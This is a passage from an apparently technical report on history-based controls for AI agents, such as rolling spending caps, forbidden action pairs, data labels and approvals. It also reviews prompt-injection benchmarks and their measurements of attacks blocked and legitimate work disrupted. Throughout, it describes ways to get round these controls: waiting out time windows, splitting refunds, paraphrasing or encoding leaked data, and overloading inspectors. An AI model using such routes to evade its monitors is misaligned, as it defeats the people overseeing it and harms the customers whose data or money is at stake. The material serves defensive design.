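A rolling cap limits how fast an agent spends, and the total keeps growing for as long as the agent continues. Over a period of length *D*, the most that can pass is

*L* × ⌈*D*/*w*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a $5,000 cap and a 24-hour window, that is $150,000 in 30 days. An agent that refunds $4,999 every day reaches $149,970 without a single denial.

A second, longer window limits this. If the company also caps refunds at $20,000 in 30 days, the same agent has refunded $19,996 after four days, and the system denies its next $4,999. The short window is still necessary because, without it, the agent could refund the whole $20,000 in one minute. Message volume also needs two windows, since a limit of 10 messages a minute stops a runaway loop quickly but allows 14,400 messages a day.

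*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for language-model traffic whose rules can limit each user's spending by day, week and month, with different responses for each window. In the sample rules, the gateway pauses a user's access for a set number of hours at the daily threshold, emails management at the weekly threshold, and warns users at 90% of a monthly limit. A pause suits a sudden burst of spending, while slower growth leaves time for a person to review it.

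Limits with different keys can work together in the same way. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example in which a group of users may make 100 requests a minute in total and each member may make 20. Every request has to pass both limits. A company could cap Dana and each of her colleagues at $5,000 a day and their department at $30,000, so that ten of them couldn't pay out $50,000 between them.

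### Split transactions in banking

The rules that implement the US Bank Secrecy Act require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000, so a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. This rule uses a running total with a fixed daily window, keyed to the person who benefits, regardless of who deposits the cash.

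A customer could still deposit $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. US law has a separate offence, called structuring, for splitting cash transactions to avoid the report. It has no time window and can extend over several days and several banks, but it depends on the customer's purpose, which a program can't determine from a list of deposits. Banks therefore combine an exact daily rule with monitoring and investigation for slower patterns.

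Agents can split transactions too, with or without bad intent. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold. The remedy is to apply the threshold to a total instead of to each payment. Refunds are best totaled by order number with no time limit, because parts of one refund belong together even if they are a month apart.

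### Waiting until the window has passed

Rolling windows are much weaker for forbidden pairs of actions. Suppose rule N covers Dana's last 24 hours and an agent reads a customer record at 10:00 on Monday. The system denies an outside email at 09:59 on Tuesday but allows the same email at 10:01. One of AWS's sample policies makes two actions mutually exclusive for two minutes, so an agent that waits three minutes can do both. An attacker can plant an instruction telling the agent to wait, and a slow agent may outlast the window by accident.

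A rolling window delays an action instead of denying it permanently. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) cites a principle from engineers at the payment company Stripe that rate limits are appropriate when users can slow down without affecting the outcome. A delayed refund is still useful to the customer, and the company wants the delay. The harm from spending and messages depends on their rate, because a company can absorb a loss of $2,000 a day or notice the problem before it grows. It therefore makes sense to leave last month's refunds out of the count, provided that a longer window covers slow accumulation.

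The age of a read is irrelevant to the harm a leak can do. A customer's address read on Monday is just as private on Tuesday, and the agent may still have it. The read should therefore count until the agent can no longer access the data.

The "since" operator, used without a time limit, can express a rule that forbids outside email after the agent reads a customer record until a trusted component confirms the record's deletion. That component has to check every place where the agent could have saved the record, including notes that other agents can open. If the agent reads another record later, the block returns.

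A rolling window suits secrets that expire, because its length can match how long the secret needs protection. A login code that works for ten minutes needs protection for ten minutes, and a company's unpublished results need it until the company publishes them.

A cap of 100 customer records a day limits how quickly an agent can copy the database, which gives the company time to react. But an agent that keeps what it reads could have 3,000 records after 30 days. If the company also cares about how many customers one leak could expose, it should count the records the agent still holds.

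### Choosing a length

For harms that depend on rate, the right window length depends on how fast the harm can grow, how long people take to notice it, and how legitimate work is spaced over time.

If the window is shorter than the time between reviews, an agent can use its full allowance more than once before anyone checks. For example, if the finance team reviews refunds once a week, a $5,000 cap over 24 hours lets the agent refund $35,000 between reviews. A company that can afford to lose only $10,000 before someone notices needs a $10,000 cap over seven days, or more frequent reviews.

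The company should then compare the cap with the largest total of legitimate refunds in any seven-day period in its logs. An average would be misleading because refunds often come in clusters, for instance after a faulty delivery. If the largest total was $12,000, a $10,000 cap would have blocked legitimate refunds. The company could raise the cap and review refunds twice a week, or have a person approve any refund that would take the seven-day total above $10,000.

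Limiting the fastest harms requires windows of seconds or minutes. An agent stuck in a loop can use up a day's allowance before anyone sees a report. A limit over a short window slows the spending enough for someone to step in.

No such calculation works for rule N, because a window short enough to allow Dana's partner email would also let a patient attacker through.

### Clocks and deleted events

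A rolling window depends on an accurate clock. If a server's clock jumps forward by a day, every event in a 24-hour window expires at once, and the full allowance returns. The decision point should therefore reject large jumps. If several servers make decisions, differences between their clocks shift the edge of the window. This matters little for a daily cap but a lot for a 30-second limit. AWS's traces include the exact timestamp its evaluator used for each request, so an auditor can check which events were inside the window.

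Slow calls also affect when the time window should start. If an agent requests a file at 10:00 and receives it at 10:20, a one-hour block that starts at the request ends only 40 minutes after the agent got the data. For a forbid rule, it is safer to start blocking at the request and count the hour from the response.

A window also can't be longer than the period for which the system keeps its records. Keeping detailed logs for 30 days to enforce a 30-day refund cap creates privacy risks. With buckets, the system can instead delete the details of each refund after a day and keep only about 30 daily totals. Like any small record, these totals can't support a later rule that needs more detail.

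### AWS's 24-hour maximum

Combining several temporal conditions doesn't extend the 24-hour maximum that AWS sets for each one, because the service deletes older events. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* and *Rate limit metrics* describe a separate rate-limiting feature that covers all of a caller's sessions, but only over very short windows.

| | Temporal policies | Gateway rate limits |
|---|---|---|
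| Longest window | 24 hours | One minute |
| Events counted together | Those of one caller in one session | Those that share chosen keys, such as user, role or tool |
| What they can limit | Calls, or the sum of an argument such as an amount | Requests, language-model tokens and open connections |

The rate limits can't add up refunds. AWS also warns against relying on them alone for security, because the gateway lets requests through when the rate-limiting service is unavailable.

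If each employee has one permanent session, a temporal policy can cap that person's refunds at $5,000 in 24 hours, but neither feature can enforce a $20,000 cap over 30 days. As with a lasting Chinese Wall, the company would have to keep the refund history elsewhere and supply the 30-day total with each request.

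## Combining scopes and letting blocked work continue

Approvals, leaks and spending each call for a different part of the history, so one tool call may have to pass several checks at once. Take Dana's $2,000 refund at step 6, and suppose the refund tool also sends the customer a free-text note. The call then has two effects, because it pays out money and sends data outside. The company requires an approval from the same task, forbids outside messages after a read under the same originating request, and caps Dana's refunds at $5,000 in any 24 hours. A manager approves the refund at 09:30 on Tuesday, and the agent tries it three times:

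| Check | History it uses | 09:05 | 09:40 | 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | T3 | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Rule N | Q2 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Rule B | Dana's last 24 hours | Deny, total $6,000 | Deny, total $6,000 | Allow, total $4,000 |
| Combined answer | | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Each rule *r*ᵢ receives its own history *h*ᵢ, and the system takes the strictest answer:

combined(*a*) = max(*r*₁(*a*, *h*₁), …, *r*ₙ(*a*, *h*ₙ)), where allow < ask < deny

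The manager's approval removes only the first denial. The refund goes through at 10:10 because Monday's first refund has left the 24-hour window by then. This assumes that denied attempts don't count toward the cap. If the system reserves $2,000 under rule B and another check then denies the refund, the system has to release the reservation so that failed attempts don't use up Dana's allowance.

### Matching the scope to the harm

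A scope suits a harm if the steps that cause the harm can't easily fall outside it and few unrelated steps fall inside it.

| Harm | Scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An action that nobody approved | The task for which a person gave the approval | The approver judged one purpose, and a later task may have another |
| A customer record reaching an outsider | The originating request, plus later work that receives the record | Sub-agents and follow-up tasks can pass the record on |
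| One employee's refunds growing too fast | The principal's last 24 hours | A new task or request would reset a narrower total |
| The same overspending, but slower | The principal's last 30 days | A daily cap alone lets the total grow without end |
| Too much refunded on one order | The order, with no time limit | Parts of one refund belong together, whoever makes them |
| One person controlling a whole payment | The voucher | The same person may safely work on other vouchers |
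| Advice to two competing clients | The human analyst, with no time limit | A person can't unlearn a client's plans |
| An agent stuck in a loop | That copy of the agent, over the last minute | Someone can step in early, and other copies can keep working |

### When a denial overrides a permission

In AWS's product, a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, so adding one can only remove permissions. This makes `forbid` rules safe to add, but their false blocks accumulate. If three rules each wrongly block 2% of legitimate calls, together they wrongly block between 2% and 6%, depending on how often they block the same calls.

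The same principle affects approvals. Suppose the company responds to complaints about rule N by adding a `permit` rule for emails that a manager has approved. The system would still deny any approved email that rule N forbids, because a `forbid` rule overrides a `permit` rule. The company has to put the exception inside rule N, so that it denies an outside email after a read unless the history contains an approval for that email. This exception doesn't change rule B, so approval to send an email can't raise the refund cap.

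If two rules return "ask", each needs its own answer. Dana can confirm that she wants an email sent, but someone responsible for customer data may have to decide whether the email's contents can leave the company.

### Why the partner email needs a release

Request scope allows step 5, the harmless partner email on Tuesday, but misses leaks through notes that two requests share. If the company applies rule N to Dana's last 24 hours to catch those leaks, the rule also blocks step 5. The methods below are meant to let the email through without releasing the record.

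Sometimes an agent can avoid the block by planning better. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should compare different ways of doing a task before it asks for more authority. If *G* is the set of permissions it has and *A*(π) is the set that plan π needs, it should first look for an adequate plan with

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Under rule N, it may be better for the agent to write to the partner before reading a customer record. This requires no new trust, because the decision point still checks every call. It doesn't help at step 5, because the read happened the day before.

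### Asking a person

An approval for step 5 should cover one email, with its recipient, text and attachments. AWS's sample policy for share sales similarly permits a sale only if someone approved the same stock and the same number of shares within the last hour. SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, goes further by having a separate custodian hold the credentials, check the approval and carry out the matching operation, so the agent cannot substitute another.

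The company now has to trust the approver's judgement, and carelessly approving step 3 would send the customer record to an outsider. The request should therefore include the whole email and a note that an agent read a customer record for Dana at 10:00 on Monday.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people make such decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

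The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance and left ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participants. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

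| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The standing-rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

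These rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and no necessary actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

The high approval rate is hard to interpret, because this group saw a request only if its rule was "ask". People who objected most strongly may have chosen "never" and dropped out of the comparison. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate is still 58% if the 31 actions blocked by "never" count as refusals. Yan also extended recruitment for this group alone, although the original random sample gave a similar result.

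Some of the overreach was probably welcome. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The study also put no real money or private data at risk. Still, it gives little reason to expect that Dana would approve step 5 and reliably refuse step 3.

Yan suggests using repeated answers to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Such a rule would spare Dana further questions about the partner, but it would also let an agent send the partner a customer record, as with the old approvals that Zhang and colleagues replayed.

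### Tracking protected values

A finer rule than rule N would block only emails that contain something from the record. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, built an enforcement point that does this within one session:

1. When a tool returns a sensitive value, such as a customer's phone number, the enforcement point stores the value and its source.
2. When an agent later proposes to send or write text, the enforcement point extracts the values in it and evens out differences in spacing, capital letters and phone formats.
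3. If a value matches a stored one, the enforcement point applies the rule for that source and destination.

The match does not depend on the agent's account of where a value came from. The system can also rewrite a message, for example by deleting a phone number and sending the rest.

In 300 test cases, the fixed rules and value matching blocked all 158 plain leaks and none of the 112 ordinary actions. They missed all ten leaks that disguised the value, and they wrongly blocked all ten harmless values that resembled sensitive ones, such as order numbers and room codes. Adding language-model checks and updated rules stopped only two more attacks.

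Chen and colleagues also compared OpenAgentFlow with AgentSpec, a rule system that received the sequence of earlier actions but no record of which sources the values came from. In a second set of 200 cases, both blocked about 95% of the attacks, but AgentSpec wrongly blocked 11 of 47 harmless actions and OpenAgentFlow only 3. This suggests that tracking where values come from can reduce false blocks without weakening protection. But the evidence is thin, because the team adapted AgentSpec to its own tests and the two systems differed by only one false block in the first set.

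At step 5, the partner email contains nothing from the customer record, so value matching would allow it. But to catch a leak on Tuesday, the company would have to keep Monday's values after the session ends. That store would carry the same privacy risk as a detailed log, and the more numbers it held, the more often an unrelated number would match by chance.

The company also has to trust that every protected value passes through a tool the system observes, and that a leak will repeat the value in recognizable form. An agent can still leak a phone number by spelling it out in words. It can also write that "the bakery on Hill Street has missed two payments", which may identify the customer without repeating any stored value.

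### How labels survive or disappear

A label such as "customer data" can follow information even when its wording changes. The usual rule gives every output the labels of all its inputs:

labels(output) = labels(input₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(inputₙ)

*SPA* (2026) applies this to a language model that runs without tools, so a summary of a customer record still counts as customer data. The output also inherits restrictions from the conditions that led the system to run that step. This matters because the existence of a message can reveal information. If an agent writes to the partner only when a particular customer has complained, even a blank email reveals that the customer complained.

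*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model processes its context as one stream of text fragments that may come from many sources. This makes more precise labels hard to keep. If the system keeps a label only on text that the model copies, the label is lost when the model paraphrases the record. If the system instead gives the output every label in the context, step 5 fails whenever the agent writes the email while Monday's record is still in the context.

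One solution is to write the email again without the customer record. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes research that identifies which inputs influenced an output and regenerates it from a smaller context, so that the new output needs fewer labels. For step 5, the system would give the model only Dana's instruction and the partner's details. This relies on the system to choose correctly what to leave out. If a note in the smaller context paraphrases the record but has lost its label, the new email can still leak information from the record.

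*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the broad labels but adds a second check. A language model compares the outgoing text with every protected record that might have influenced it and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal the record. This checker can detect paraphrases and coded references that value matching would miss. The checker would presumably allow the partner email. But a model now decides whether protected data may leave, and one mistaken SAFE is enough to leak it.

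### Separate contexts and fixed forms

The system can also continue the blocked work in a context that has never contained the record. Zhou and Zhang describe APPA, which continues work in isolated branches after its checks block a call. For step 5, a new branch would start with Dana's instruction but without Monday's notes or memory. Rule N would then check what has entered that branch rather than everything Dana's agents have read.

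The company has to trust that nothing carries the record into the branch. Silverlock's classified inputs address the same risk. The application should pass on Dana's own words rather than a summary by the first agent, which might contain customer data.

If the agent can't work without the record, the company can restrict what the agent writes, as in Silverlock's nightly reconciliation. The partner email might contain only a meeting date and a status of confirmed, moved or cancelled. A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no field carries at most one bit, but 34 yes-or-no messages are enough to transmit any ten-digit phone number. A fixed form therefore also needs a limit on the number of messages, and the company has to trust the form's designer not to include a field that reveals too much.

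A short answer can also do a lot of damage if the system treats it as permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no data, but a "yes" can lead the workflow to release a confidential document. The system has to check the source's authority to approve the release as well as the form of its answer.

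### Authorized declassification

Declassification is an authorized release of restricted information. Suppose the partner needs the number of complaints about a product, which an agent can find only by reading customer records. The total inherits the "customer data" label, although it may be harmless. Someone responsible for the records could approve sending "17 complaints in September" to the partner.

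A safe release specifies what may leave, who approved it, where it may go and when. In *Agent libOS*, a release works once and applies only to one actor, one destination, one text and particular versions of the sources and policy. If the agent changes the text after approval, the release no longer applies. No such system controls what the recipient does with the message after delivery.

The release should apply only to the approved text and leave the read in the history. If the system deleted the read, the agent's next email could contain the whole record. The system should also record each release, because several can reveal more together than separately. If the company sends the partner a total of 17 complaints and later a total of 16 "without Ms Silva", the partner can infer that Ms Silva complained. GAAP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, could help because it keeps a history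 of disclosures across tasks.

The main new requirement is trusting the person or program that can release data. *SafeFlow* (2026) doesn't let a language model authorize a release, although the model's explanation can point to evidence for one. Releasing data, or declassification, is easily confused with endorsement, which lets a system treat data from an untrusted source as reliable. Endorsing a customer record as accurate doesn't make it public. Under the rules in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a password labelled secret keeps that label after endorsement.

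Declassification is a poor fit for step 5 because the partner email contains no customer data to release. The approver would have to confirm that the email is unrelated to the record, which *Agent libOS* doesn't do automatically. Writing the email in a separate context is simpler.

### Investigating before denying

A system can also respond to suspicion by gathering more evidence. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to answer each access request with allow, deny or challenge. Fixed policies set a minimum level of security, and a reasoning engine on top of them takes into account the user's job, current assignments and earlier actions, as well as the sensitivity of the data.

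A challenge may require a user to explain a request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks more serious, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. Some containments end when the user passes a challenge, while others last until the security team lifts them. The engine prepares much of its information in advance so that simple decisions are fast, but slower investigations take minutes.

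In one example, SalesGenie, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a confidential strategy document. Its user works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and policy requires a relevant work assignment for such documents. The system asks the user to confirm that the access was intentional and asks the team that owns the document to approve it. When these challenges fail and a longer investigation finds more suspicious behaviour, the system contains the user.

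For step 5, the system could hold the partner email, ask Dana for a reason, and compare her answer with the email and with Monday's record. Valente and Zalewski describe a similar check for a person who tries to email data to a personal account. Asking Dana to touch a security key instead would show that she is present, which helps if someone has stolen her password. It would not help if a planted instruction has misled the agent, because Dana is at her desk and may touch the key without reading the email.

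The company has to trust both the engine's picture of each person's work, which may be out of date, and the answers people give. A plausible explanation could be enough to get the record released. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early internal deployments improve misuse detection, but it gives no figures. Neither publication gives a rate of false blocks.

Some designs don't let an investigation grant permission. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) has options between "allow" and "block", including asking the user, inspecting a script and running it in an isolated environment. An investigation can make a decision stricter, but permission must come from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent. So if rule N has already denied the partner email, an investigation that finds no problem can't release it.

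The company could get around this by changing rule N from "deny" to "allow only after an inspection". The inspection would then remove no denial, but a wrong result would still let the record out, so the company would have to trust the inspector as much as before.

Investigating only some actions may reduce false blocks. On a public benchmark of 1,220 proposed actions, Chen and colleagues used rules and a small model first, then sent 502 cases to a larger model. The combined system wrongly interrupted 1.96% of safe actions, compared with 11.41% when the larger model judged every action. Such a check might delay the partner email only briefly. If the inspector is unavailable, however, the system has to keep holding the email, because sending it unchecked would let an attacker evade rule N by overloading the inspector.

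## What tests show about protection and blocked work

A useful test of a history rule measures both the harm it stops and the work it disrupts:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attempted attacks that reach their goal |
| Utility | The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes |
| False block rate | The share of legitimate actions that the system denies |
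| Delay | The time that the check adds to a call or a task |

Utility and false blocks are different, because an agent may find another way to finish a task after a false block, and may fail a task even when no action is denied. Most of the tests below report utility.

Attack success alone is misleading, since a system that denies every call would score a perfect 0%. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, compared their own system with 13 other defenses. These are some of the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks:

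| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter: limits the agent's tools | 0% | 0% |
| PI Detector: looks for injected instructions | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| AttriGuard: tests whether outside content caused a call | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| RATION | 1.4% | 63.3% |

All four defenses nearly eliminate attacks, but two of them also stop almost all the work.

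A cautious model can also produce a low attack success rate, as Claude did in Zhang and colleagues' study of old approvals.

### APC with a compromised model

To measure APC's protection separately from the model's own resistance to attacks, Muruaga inserted AgentDojo's attack call into each run after the first legitimate tool call. This simulates a model that an attacker already controls. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 609 task-attack pairs, each tested with and without APC.

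| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC | Check credited with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing data out, office | 90.0% | 0% | Prohibited pair, approval and intent |
| Sending money to the attacker, banking | 75.0% | 0% | Prohibited pair |
| Changing a password, banking | 87.5% | 0% | Prohibited pair |
| Emailing data out, travel | 90.0% | 0% | Prohibited pair |
| Posting data on a web page, Slack | 100% | 0% | Prohibited pair |
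| Sending data in a direct message, Slack | 100% | 0% | Prohibited series |
| Deleting files or emails, office | 48.8% | 5.0% | Intent |
| Creating calendar events, office | 97.5% | 30.0% | Intent |
| Changing a scheduled payment, banking | 87.5% | 12.5% | Intent |
| Making bookings or calendar entries, travel | 86.7% | 0% | Intent |

Some attacks failed even without APC because the inserted call came too early, for example before the agent had read the data to steal.

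The history rules account for most of the protection against data theft. The intent check compares a call with the resources and types of action declared before the session, so it needs no history. It reduced destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% overall, and manipulation, such as unwanted calendar events, from 90.5% to 12.1%. The last column shows Muruaga's attribution. He did not run AgentDojo with each check alone, so each check's own effect is unknown, especially for office email.

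Eighteen attacks got past APC. In 14, the attack was the same type of action as the legitimate task. The other four deleted files after reading, and the list of prohibited pairs did not include a read followed by a delete. Adding that pair would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked agents that need to read files before deleting them, unless their declared intent allowed both.

InjecAgent, another benchmark, tests the history rules more directly. It supplies a record of earlier steps and checks whether APC would deny the attacker's next call. APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause harm directly. The attacks it let through needed only one permitted action, so the history rules had no combination of actions to prohibit.

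On Agent Security Bench, APC blocked all 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used the two mislabelled export tools described earlier. When the list of pairs was incomplete, all 200 disruptive attacks succeeded.

These tests, the delegation scenarios, Muruaga's own attacks and the utility runs make up his total of 3,154 instances. The instances are not all independent, because the AgentDojo attack and utility tests draw on the same combinations.

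### What APC costs

Muruaga measured utility with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 task-attack combinations and averaged the results of three runs. In the strict setting, any action that needed approval failed. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved calls that met every requirement except approval.

| Environment | Without APC | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
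| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Average change, in percentage points | | −13.9 | −8.6 |

Missing approvals therefore explain 5.3 points of the strict setting's loss. The figures don't show how much of the remaining 8.6 points comes from the history rules and how much from the intent check. Yan's experiment showed that real approvers make mistakes. Muruaga corrected unworkable policies for these environments before the final runs, so a first deployment elsewhere might block more work.

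The checks are fast. On an idle laptop, the median decision took 0.05 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, excluding the network, the model and writing to an external audit store. Uchibeke's median of 53 milliseconds for an authorization service suggests that the surrounding infrastructure adds much more delay than the history lookup.

Good rules about single calls may be enough to stop the attacks in AgentDojo, so success there doesn't prove that a system needs history. Progent controls which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. With hand-written policies, it also stopped every attack in the environments tested. It completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, slightly more than APC in the interactive setting.

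### Rules tested on recorded runs

Many recorded runs contain too little history to test such rules properly. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded tool calls through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against temporal rules. Each of their five rules required an earlier approval for one class of risky action, such as deleting data, spending money or sending data outside. Each check used one recorded run as its history.

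In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking runs, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. They also flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark of attacks made up of harmless-looking calls. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

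The AgentDojo results barely depend on history. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve later actions, so the logs contain no approvals and the rules flag every action they class as risky.

Rules that used data from earlier calls were more precise. One flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data, and another did the same for email recipients.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
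|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any data sent outside | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

This table includes only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Across all the models' recordings, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 harmless office runs.

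Attackers could also falsify this extra history. A planted line that looked like a directory entry made the attacker's account or address count as known in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting only values returned by a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The fix would still fail if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

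Labelling matters too. With four different ways of assigning tools to classes, the share of harmless AgentDojo runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

### Enforcement while the agent works

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested history rules on live agents. Its system, Agent-C, translates a rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order" into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether a proposed call would break the rule, given the run so far. If it would, the model has to generate another call. Some rules also depend on the current database, such as a rule that a refund must go to the original payment method.

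The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. The baselines were an unrestricted agent, the rule system AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge. The table shows utility on ordinary tasks.

| Model and tasks | Unrestricted | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 53.3% |
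| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.8% |

Agent-C followed the policy in every run and never completed a harmful task, while unrestricted Claude completed 29.4% of the harmful retail tasks. Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it lets through satisfies the written rules. The utility results are more informative, but a task counts toward utility only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy. Some of Agent-C's utility gain may therefore come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking a rule.

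Agent-C's checks and repeated attempts take time. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that enforces similar rules. A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, if the approval service works, the agent must obtain approval before any refund. ContrAgent tracks each contract as a state machine during the session and rejects any call that would break it.

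A live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash used 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. The policy permitted some tasks and prohibited others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% | None |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
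| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The second model blocked the same share of prohibited tasks as ContrAgent but also prevented most permitted work. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45% of prohibited tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

The benchmark's procedures suit ContrAgent because they are explicit enough to turn into contracts. A company with vague procedures would have to make them precise first. The contracts combine history rules with limits on single calls, so the test doesn't show how much the history rules contributed.

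### What running totals add in RATION

RATION gives a more direct estimate because Du and colleagues added its controls one at a time. Before a task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a total number of emails. RATION also limits which tools the agent may use and sets thresholds for tool calls, actions with side effects and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile across earlier harmless runs of similar tasks.

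RATION blocks calls that break an explicit limit. When a call exceeds a threshold, the agent has to reconsider and the threshold rises by half, so it is not a firm cap. Earlier runs help set the thresholds, but only the current task counts toward them.

The tests used GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn and GPT-5.4 on the telecom part of DTap, a benchmark with attacks in 14 domains. Each row adds a control to the controls in the rows above it.

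| Controls | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| Explicit totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Behaviour thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

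Of the controls tested, only the totals and behaviour thresholds depend on history. The totals reduced attack success by 13.3 percentage points on AgentDyn but only 2.5 points on the telecom tasks. The behaviour thresholds reduced it by 4.5 points on AgentDyn and had no effect on the telecom tasks. Limits on single calls had the largest effect on both sets of tasks. These estimates depend on the order in which the team added the controls, because a later control can stop only the attacks that earlier ones missed.

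With all controls active, attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on all of DTap and to at most 1.4% on AgentDyn, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Without attacks, utility was between 5 points lower and about 2 points higher than the undefended agent's.

Attacks adapted to RATION succeed more often. An automated search for such attacks raised the success rate on the telecom tasks to 15.7%, mainly by manipulating tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

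### A test that changes only the scope

APC and ContrAgent use the history of a whole session, while the monitor study, Agent-C and RATION use only the history of a single run. None of the five studies compares different scopes of history under the same rules in its main results. Zhang and colleagues did lengthen the history while keeping the gate fixed, but they measured attacks, not false blocks.

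The benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing scopes. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record no real times, so they can't be used to test rolling windows. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including its time, actor and session. Comparing scopes would also require recording the task and the originating request.

A company could run the comparison on several weeks of its own agents' logs:

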